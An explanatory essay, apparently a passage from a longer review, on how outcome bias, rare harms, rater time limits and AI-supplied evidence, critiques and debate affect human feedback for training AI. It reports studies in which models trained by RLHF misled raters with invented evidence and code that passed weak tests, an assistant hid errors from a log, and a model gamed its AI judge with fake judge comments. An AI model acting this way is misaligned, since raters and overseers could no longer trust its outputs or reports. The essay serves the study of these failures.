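The students rated the physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), with a reminder to judge the quality of the thinking. They knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the man's death or survival was no evidence about that thinking. Their average rating was still 0.85 when he survived and −0.05 when he died.

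Across seven pairs of cases like this one, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in 9%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Each student saw both versions, some way apart, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect. In the wider set of experiments, participants who were asked said outcomes should not count, but they still took outcomes into account in their ratings.

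Twenty students are too few to measure the size of the bias well. In a preregistered replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people and had different people rate each version. FORRT, an organisation that records replications, lists this one as successful. Lewis and Simmons (2020) call the bias pervasive and cite demonstrations since the original study, including some on ethical decisions.

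*Hindsight bias* is a related mistake about probability. People who know what happened think it was easier to predict than it was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people read a scenario and estimated the chances of different outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them what had happened and asked them to estimate the chances as people who didn't know would. They gave the actual outcome a higher probability than uninformed people did.

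Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their cases to keep hindsight bias out of the results. A chatbot user whose investment has failed usually doesn't know what the odds were. She may wrongly think the failure was easy to foresee, and then blame the chatbot more than would be fair even if it had been.

A user isn't always wrong to blame the chatbot for a bad outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is fair evidence against a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A user can rarely see what information a chatbot had, so ending up with an unsuitable television gives her some reason to suspect that it ignored its product list. But she is wrong to keep counting the outcome against the chatbot after learning that the list lacked the relevant information and that the chatbot had said so.

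### How much does averaging help?

Luck matters less in training than in a single malpractice case, because a developer can average over many ratings. Suppose one piece of advice succeeds 90% of the time and another 70%. Two users try one each, and their results are independent. The better advice succeeds while the worse one fails in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of such pairs, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. In the remaining 66%, both succeed or both fail. The table shows what happens when more users try each piece of advice and we count the successes.

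| Users trying each piece of advice | Better advice has more successes | Worse advice has more successes | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 10 | 81% | 7% | 12% |
| 50 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

Fifty users are enough here, but the number rises steeply as the gap between the success rates narrows. If the rates were 90% and 88%, it would take roughly 2,700 users per piece of advice to rank the two correctly 99% of the time. Simulated outcomes would make this easier, since a developer can run the same decision through a simulator as often as she likes, but the average would then be only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities.

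The 66% of pairs with equal results can cause a problem that averaging doesn't solve. A rater who has to pick a winner when the outcomes are equal may pick the reply that was more pleasant to read. Suppose the worse advice is more flattering and so wins 70% of these ties. Adding the 7% of pairs in which it had the better result, it wins 7% + 0.7 × 66%, or about 53%, of all comparisons. Training would favour it even though every rater saw the outcomes and followed them whenever they differed. Letting raters declare a tie avoids this, because the better advice then wins 27 of every 34 comparisons that have a winner.

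Another remedy is to have raters judge the advice by what was knowable when the chatbot gave it. Telling them to do so is not enough, since Baron and Hershey's students had those instructions and all the relevant odds, and the outcome still affected their ratings. Hiding the outcome would prevent outcome bias, but it would also remove the information that made hindsight useful.

The two can be combined, because outcomes are legitimate evidence about the odds in similar cases. A developer could follow up a thousand recommendations of one kind, find that 70% worked, and give raters that figure when they judge a new recommendation, without telling them how the new one turned out. Raters could also penalize an unfounded claim that happened to be true. In the earlier television example, one buyer in ten gets the 8K she was promised and has nothing to complain about. A rater who knows those odds,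 and knows that the chatbot had no further information, can still mark the claim down.

### Harm too rare to appear in the ratings

Suppose a piece of advice leads to disaster for one in 1,000 people who follow it. If 100 people follow it and rate it, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that none of them will have had a disaster. A developer would need about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

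Raters who see how advice turned out for them may still approve of advice that is bad on average. For example, a chatbot might recommend an insurance policy that saves every customer $10 but leaves one in 1,000 with an uncovered loss of $50,000. Customers lose an average of $40 each, but 999 in 1,000 are $10 better off and have reason to click thumbs-up. Collecting more ratings won't change that proportion.

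A thumbs-up or a choice between two replies records a person's preference, but not how much is at stake. Averaging the dollar amounts at stake would reveal the problem, but only with data from thousands of customers. When the harm has no price, as with a damaged friendship, raters would have to judge how bad it was, and they may use the scale differently from one another. Developers can also look for severe cases directly instead of waiting for them to affect an average.

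Rare harms can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs in 0.076% of ordinary Claude conversations. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain no such case about 93% of the time. At the same rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 cases.

### Asking too soon

Benefits can also reverse after the rating. At the United States Air Force Academy, students can't choose their professors in required courses, and everyone taking introductory calculus at the same time sits the same exam. The professors mark it together, each marking one question for all the students, so no professor can raise their own class's results by marking generously. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used this arrangement to study 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West estimated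 how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in the later compulsory courses that build on it.

Students tended to give better evaluations to professors who raised their calculus results, but worse evaluations to professors who raised their results in later courses. The correlation between the professors' rankings in student evaluations and their rankings for calculus results was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. For results in later courses, it was −0.31. The professor who ranked last for later results came sixth in the student evaluations.

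Students of less experienced professors tended to do better in calculus and worse afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that these professors may have taught more narrowly to the exam, which all the professors could see in advance, but they had no direct evidence of what went on in class.

Students evaluate a course after weeks or months of classes, but that can still be too early for them to know whether it taught them what they will need next. The same could happen with a chatbot that does a student's homework. She might rate it highly when the assignment comes back, before she finds out that she is unprepared for the exam.

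Random assignment makes it unlikely that certain professors simply had better students. But the differences between professors were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by about 0.6% of the points available. The negative link between evaluations and later results was also statistically weaker than the positive link with current results. Carrell and West's summary of an earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, said only that evaluations were poor predictors of later achievement. The results give good reason to doubt that professors get better evaluations for producing lasting learning, but weaker reason to think they get worse ones for it.

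Waiting longer and asking students again might not have been enough here, because a student who struggles with engineering may not trace the trouble back to her calculus professor. Carrell and West compared the evaluations with later grades and did not ask students to evaluate their old professors again. When later success can be checked, a developer can measure it directly instead of relying on the user to work out the cause. For questions such as whether a novel was worth reading or whether a difficult conversation with a friend went well, later opinions may be the only evidence.

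### Following people up

The UK government's AI Security Institute showed that researchers can collect such opinions from a large group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people who broadly represented the British population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and how they felt.

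About 95% of participants came back for the second session. The researchers had raised its pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 and gave each group up to a week to answer. People were equally likely to drop out after each kind of conversation.

About 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Those who followed it rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better than those who didn't. But people in the control group who had followed advice about their hobbies reported the same difference, and on average the personal advice seemed no more helpful than the hobby advice. Without the control group, the ratings would have made the chatbot look clearly successful. People who act on advice may already be more willing to make changes in their lives, or may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Luettgau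 and colleagues also had to rely on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice.

A later rating can therefore give a chatbot credit for improvements that it didn't cause. A developer comparing two replies should assign them at random and compare the later ratings, since people's general optimism then affects both groups alike. Both groups should also answer at the same stage, because feelings and opinions can change over time. In the UK study, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated sessions, found that people rated a chatbot as more useful over time whether or not it was personalised to them.

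Follow-up gets harder over longer periods. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and followed up about a year later. Only 439 of them (37%) completed the second survey. Because people who return may differ from those who don't, the researchers applied a statistical correction, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

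Without such assumptions, the missing answers leave a wide range of possibilities. Suppose 80% of those who reply say that a chatbot helped them. If 95% of users replied, the true share among all users is between 76%, if it helped none of the missing users, and 81%, if it helped all of them. If 37% replied, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

The bias is likely to be worst if people harmed by a chatbot stop using it, because a rating button inside the app can't reach them. The Character.AI researchers contacted participants directly, so they did reach some former users. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 no longer used chatbots at all.

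## Does more time make raters harder to mislead?

More time helps people catch mistakes they already know how to recognise. It is less clear whether more time also protects them from a model that has become better at sounding right, because a widely cited experiment on this problem gave all its raters the same few minutes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested small language models before and after RLHF on two checkable tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. A rater, who could read the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it and write her own tests. The raters were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew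 Python, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The table shows the false-positive rate, which is how often raters accepted a wrong output as correct.

| Task, and what training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

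The rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last, while the models got hardly any better at either task. The raters used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they had not become careless.

The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. The original model's arguments for wrong answers often contained contradictions or irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, the invented or selective evidence was more convincing, and the fallacies were subtler. The faulty programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that programmers look for first. Some passed every test the rater wrote but failed the full set of tests.

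Wen and colleagues limited the time but never varied it, so their results don't show what a longer limit would have done. It would probably have mattered for the questions, where the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a rater gets through less than a fifth of the passage in three minutes. With half an hour, she could have read all of it and noticed that the model had invented a quotation. More time might have mattered less for the programs, since a student who can't follow the code in ten minutes may not follow it in an hour either.

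### Was the training realistic?

The question-answering result is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the experiment's code and found that the reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model in training was given only the opening of each passage. GPT-4o estimated that in about 87% of cases the opening was not enough to answer the question.

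They then repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and the full passages. This time accuracy rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human ratings, so the experiment does not show how convincing people would have found the corrected model's remaining mistakes.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. If so, the reward model stood in for a rater too rushed to read the passage, and the rerun suggests how much training could gain from a rater who reads all of it. But the rerun gave the full passage to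 both the language model and the reward model, so it is unclear which change raised accuracy.

One of the original reward models was trained on judgments from people who had no time limit. According to Wen's team, those people couldn't see the whole passage either, though they had other help.

The programming result is harder to dismiss. The cuts affected about a third of the programming problems, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

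### Judging the same headline twice

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, varied how long people had to judge whether headlines from social media described something that had really happened. Half the headlines were true. About 600 people first had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little attention for reasoning. They then saw the same headline again and answered with no time limit. Another 400 people answered only once, with no time limit.

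On the second look, people believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones as before. The regression estimates imply that the odds of believing a false headline fell by about a third, so someone who at first believed 30% of the false headlines would now believe about 23%. The researchers had given them no new information, so a little thought was apparently enough to correct some mistakes. But the experiment removed the memory task along with the time limit, so the extra time may not explain all of the improvement.

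Thinking it over did not make people less partisan. Bago and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe headlines that suited their own party, and that this bias was equally strong in their quick and slow answers. They also found no sign that reasoning made the bias worse, which some psychologists had expected because they thought it would help people defend what they already believed.

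The first answer also influenced the second. On headlines that were politically neutral or unwelcome to the reader, people who had already answered in a hurry gave less accurate final answers than people who answered only once, even though both groups had unlimited time for them. A developer who wants a considered rating should therefore not ask the same person for a snap rating first.

### Moral questions

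Extra time has an inconsistent effect on answers to moral questions. According to one influential theory, people first refuse to harm anyone, then become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several as they reflect. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, tested this by randomly assigning 1,102 people in three countries either to answer within 35 seconds or to wait 35 seconds before answering. Those in a hurry accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of cases and those who waited in 45.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. In one dilemma, where the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge, the hurried group was clearly more willing to push (25% against 15%), the opposite of what the theory predicts. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found a shift in the same direction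 among 119 Japanese students, from 52.9% accepting the sacrifice when they answered quickly to 43.7% when they deliberated.

For rating AI output, it matters more whether time helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported in 2012 that a strong argument had more influence on people's moral judgment if they had time to think about it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two attempts to repeat their experiment, with 347 and 717 Czech students. The students read a strong or a weak argument in defence of a consensual sexual relationship between adult siblings, and some had two minutes to think about it. The two minutes did not change how much the argument's strength mattered in either attempt. FORRT's entry on the 2012 paper lists two more failed replications, at least one of which used puzzles rather than extra time to get people to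 reflect.

Time affects some choices about fairness. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) had 1,500 people divide money, and those under time pressure more often preferred equal shares to a larger total. Time pressure did not change participants' opinions on selling kidneys and other controversial trades. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) found that time pressure made players of a cooperation game less likely to punish others on moral grounds at their own expense.

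None of these results shows that the slower answer was better. Researchers can check a headline against what happened, but to judge which division of money was better, they would have to show people both of their answers and ask which they stand by. Most of these experiments could not do this, because they tested each person under only one time condition.

### Why slow ratings can agree less

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read while choosing the more helpful of two chatbot replies, the standard task in RLHF. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

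Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and switched between the two replies more often.

People slow down when two replies are hard to choose between, and they also disagree more about such pairs, so lower agreement among slow ratings doesn't show that slow reading makes ratings worse. Tinghög and colleagues similarly warn that a slow answer to a moral dilemma may only mean that the person was torn. In this invented example, time improves agreement on both easy and hard pairs, but the slow ratings still agree less overall.

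| | Agreement on easy pairs | Agreement on hard pairs | Share of ratings on hard pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings | 80% | 55% | 10% | 77.5% |
| Slow ratings | 85% | 60% | 80% | 65% |

To test whether more time makes raters harder to mislead, an experimenter has to assign the extra time at random. The experimenter also needs a better measure than agreement between raters, where one exists, because raters who are misled by the same invented statistic can agree with each other and still be wrong.

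The recordings show that raters often skipped the end of a reply, especially the one they rejected. Of the raters who re-read anything, 74% returned last to the reply they then chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before submitting. If so, raters spend some of the extra time confirming a decision rather than looking for reasons to change it.

### Which mistakes can a rater find with more time?

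Extra time helps a rater find a mistake only if she would recognise it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were on every screen.

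Participants who took longer were no more accurate in a simple comparison, but they were more accurate after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. This is weak evidence about the effect of time because the times weren't randomly assigned. The kinds of error are more informative. With more time, a rater can find swapped digits or check a claim against a text she has in front of her, but if spotting the error takes knowledge of emissions accounting or a document she has never seen, she also needs training, an expert, or perhaps an AI system that points out the problem.

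Even experts don't always judge better by a slower method. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. Scoring a document against a detailed checklist took a median of 4.7 minutes, while choosing the better of two took 1.9. The quick choices matched the intended order 67% of the time and the checklist scores only 54%, barely better than chance. But the better documents were also longer, and a follow-up suggested that length accounted for about two-thirds of the quick choices' advantage over chance. The lawyers may have been recognising thorough work, or they may have just liked longer documents, in which case a model trained on their choices could gain approval by padding.

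### What longer ratings cost

Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' 242 hours at $48,500, or about $200 an hour. *PlaylistEval* (2026) reports paying online workers an average of $8.23 an hour to compare pairs of AI answers, which typically took them 7 to 11 minutes. The table applies these two rates to 10,000 comparisons, the number the shopping study used for each task.

| Time per comparison | Total hours | Cost at $8.23 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
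|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 333 | $2,700 | $67,000 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | $13,700 | $333,000 |

For the price of one ten-minute rating, a developer could buy five two-minute ratings and take the majority verdict. If each quick rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time, so a single slow rating would have to be more accurate than that to be the better purchase. But when most raters are likely to misjudge an output, the majority is wrong more often than a single quick rater. If each rater has a 65% chance of accepting a wrong answer, as in the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, at least three out of five will accept it about 76% of the time. Slow ratings are most valuable for outputs like these, provided that the rater has what she needs to check them.

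Neither paying raters for more time nor enforcing it with an on-screen timer guarantees that they will use it to think. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation practice, recommends hourly pay based on how long the work actually takes, since a flat fee can leave slower workers with very low wages. Bonuses are less promising. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of their participants, which did not improve accuracy, and Wen and colleagues' raters accepted more wrong answers despite higher pay for correct verdicts.

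The same minimum time would not suit every rater or every task. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one person took a median of 108 seconds to judge a pair of short stories and another took 418, on the same 60 pairs. People labelling tweets for *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others, so making them wait would probably have wasted money. A developer could instead have raters judge a small sample slowly, see where their verdicts differ from the quick ones, and pay for extra time only on similar outputs. She could also use the sample to train a system that predicts slow judgments from quick ones.

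## Does more information help when an AI supplies or selects it?

Extra information helps raters most when they can check it themselves, such as a quotation from a named source. If an AI also tells them what to conclude, they tend to do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out. Hearing two AIs argue opposite sides has helped people in some experiments but not in others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks whose answers can be checked.

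### What a rater rewards when she sees only part of what happened

When an AI system browses the web or runs commands, the rater often sees only a summary or a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches a model in this situation. In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit that needs the driver. The user reads only the log, and the assistant can keep error messages out of it.

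Installing only the driver is worth 1 to the user. If the assistant also tries to install CUDA, the total is 11 if it succeeds, −4 if it fails and the log shows the failure, and −5 if the failure is hidden, because she dislikes having errors hidden. In this example, CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped or hid a failure. If she gives each explanation a 50% chance, she values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, whichever happened.

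| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True average value | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best choice, but hiding them looks better to the user, because it makes a result worth −5 look like one worth −2. RLHF rewards the assistant for how its work looks, so it teaches the assistant to hide errors. Logging errors would look better to the user only if she were more than 83% sure that a log with no errors meant a hidden failure.

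Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A model shows it if its behaviour looks better to the rater than the best possible behaviour does and makes her overestimate the results more on average. In the example, she overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 and judges honest logging correctly.

In *overjustification*, the model sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating its behaviour. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only 10% of the time, and the user is 90% sure that a log with no CUDA output means a hidden failure. The assistant should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, but she estimates its value at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the result is worth −2.5, which she estimates correctly, so RLHF favours it. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show her that it isn't hiding a failure.

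The researchers prove that if the best behaviour doesn't look best to the rater, and RLHF chooses a worse one that does, that behaviour must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, a log that events fully determine, and raters whose ratings follow the Bradley-Terry formula, based on how well they think things went.

### Can training allow for the rater's blind spots?

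If a developer knows what the rater can't see and what the rater assumes about it, the developer can account for this in training by inferring the values that would explain the rater's choices, given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF had picked the wrong behaviour, and it fixed three of them.

It failed in the case shown in the table. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the ratings give only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward that hugely favours success with errors hidden can fit the ratings as well as the user's real values do, and more ratings of the same kind won't show which is correct. The researchers attributed one of their three successes to luck because a similar ambiguity remained in that case.

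The correction also needs an accurate description of the rater's beliefs. Small mistakes in the description do little harm if the ratings are otherwise enough to determine her values. But it would be hard to write down what a real person assumes about a log of several thousand lines, and showing her more of the log may be easier. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap ratings from people who saw part of what happened with a few expensive ones from people who saw everything.

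An AI may choose what to show the rater, and it may even be the AI under review. The mathematical model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that events alone determine what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures her that they are growing.

### Search results and quotations

When an AI picks a quotation for a rater, she still has most of the work to do, because she has to read it and decide whether it supports the claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work raters should see. The fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

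The raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time. Ten separate groups of about 72 people worked either without help or with one of nine kinds of help.

Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for raters who saw the search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. None of the other kinds of help improved accuracy reliably. Quotations raised accuracy by 8 percentage points where the AI's unseen verdict was right, and didn't measurably lower it where the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% where the AI was right but did worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind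 paper, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

The evidence for quotations is encouraging but modest. The researchers tested nine kinds of help, so chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. They repeated the test with more raters and found 75.1% accuracy, but had no new unaided group for comparison. The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, quotations no longer made a difference on the hard sentences, and the fullest version of the AI's output made raters less accurate.

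People can also be misled when they search for evidence themselves. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants checked GPT-4's answers by researching them online and became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

### Critiques written by an AI

An AI that writes a critique decides what is wrong with an output and argues for its opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early results. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that AI critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and in code written by AI, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced work that was harder to criticise. As models grow, better critiques may therefore only offset the added difficulty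 of finding flaws in their work.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge, using AI judges on programming and logic problems. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score combined how well it identified correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over hearing the solver alone, mostly because the judge rejected more wrong answers. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

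In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after a critic gave its opinion, and tended to repeat that opinion as if it were evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test in advance whether a critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

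Human raters also differ in how readily they check an AI's work. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, Beck and colleagues found that people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors. More sceptical people changed more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. A developer could therefore get different ratings from the same critiques by recruiting different raters.

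A critic can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge in place of human raters. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy eventually fell. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every answer.

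When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers directly. The steady accuracy after the peak matters more than the small rise at the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it, though a short word limit can also keep it from explaining a subtle error.

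### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each AI is meant to expose the other's false claims and omissions. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weaker and more mixed benefits when the judge had the same material as the debaters. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from the debaters quoting the hidden passage.

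Two later experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the right answer about half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Of the judges who started with the right answer and then met an adviser who argued against it, only 49.3% kept their answer.

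*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even random changes of mind would have improved its score, and its final accuracy was not far above 50%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

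An adviser who is wrong half the time does not represent a capable chatbot well. Recchia and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question an AI that they knew was usually right, and its initial answers were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. They got 71% correct, less than the 75% they would have got by always copying the AI's initial answers.

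Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. They moved less towards the AI's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. Reading both arguments first could therefore still help against a model that has learned to make wrong answers convincing, even if it has no overall benefit today.

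However, Jain and colleagues found no benefit when their fact-checker presented an argument for each verdict. Raters were about as accurate as without help, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right, so they may have ignored both arguments. They did significantly worse than raters who saw only the search results and quotations.

Debate also doesn't remove the advantage of a more effective style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about which suspect had committed the crime in a detective story. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common biases in judgment. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have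 less effect. But training would also select the most effective speeches, because it rewards whatever wins.

### Why more facts can leave a rater worse off

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion suggest that facts are a powerful way to change people's minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had chatbots argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Across three studies with 76,977 British adults, they measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

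A chatbot told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts and evidence also worked better than instructions to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

Many of the extra claims were false. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. In another test, the researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and had open-source chatbots send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate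 claims by 2.2 points. Imitating persuasive conversations instead raised the chatbots' accuracy but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

The chatbots seem to have made false claims because they made so many claims overall. When the researchers told one chatbot to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Removing every false claim might therefore preserve much of the persuasive effect.

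Hackenburg and colleagues did not separately test one-sided selections of true facts, but a simple calculation shows how these could mislead a rater. Suppose she has to judge whether a supplement improves sleep, and 20 equally good studies exist, of which eight suggest that it works and 12 that it doesn't. She starts with a 50% belief that it works and treats whatever she reads as a fair sample. Each favourable study she reads multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5.

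| What she reads | Her probability that the supplement works |
|---|---|
| 4 favourable studies | 84% |
| All 8 favourable studies | 96% |
| All 20 studies | 16% |
| 4 studies from each side | 50% |
| All 8 favourable studies and 4 of the unfavourable ones | 84% |
| All 20, but she gives unfavourable ones half weight because they are hard to follow | 69% |

An assistant that wants a rater to believe that a supplement works can persuade her more easily with eight favourable studies than with four, even if every study is real and accurately summarised. If she knew that the assistant was leaving out unfavourable studies, she could allow for this only if she had some idea of how many there were, which is hard to guess from the studies she is shown.

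### When does an opposing source correct the slant?

The obvious remedy is to have someone else present the missing studies, which brings her from 96% down to 16% in the table. But if each side can present only four studies, she ends up at 50%, because she never learns that one side had more studies. A length limit keeps a critic from winning by volume, but it can also hide how much evidence each side has.

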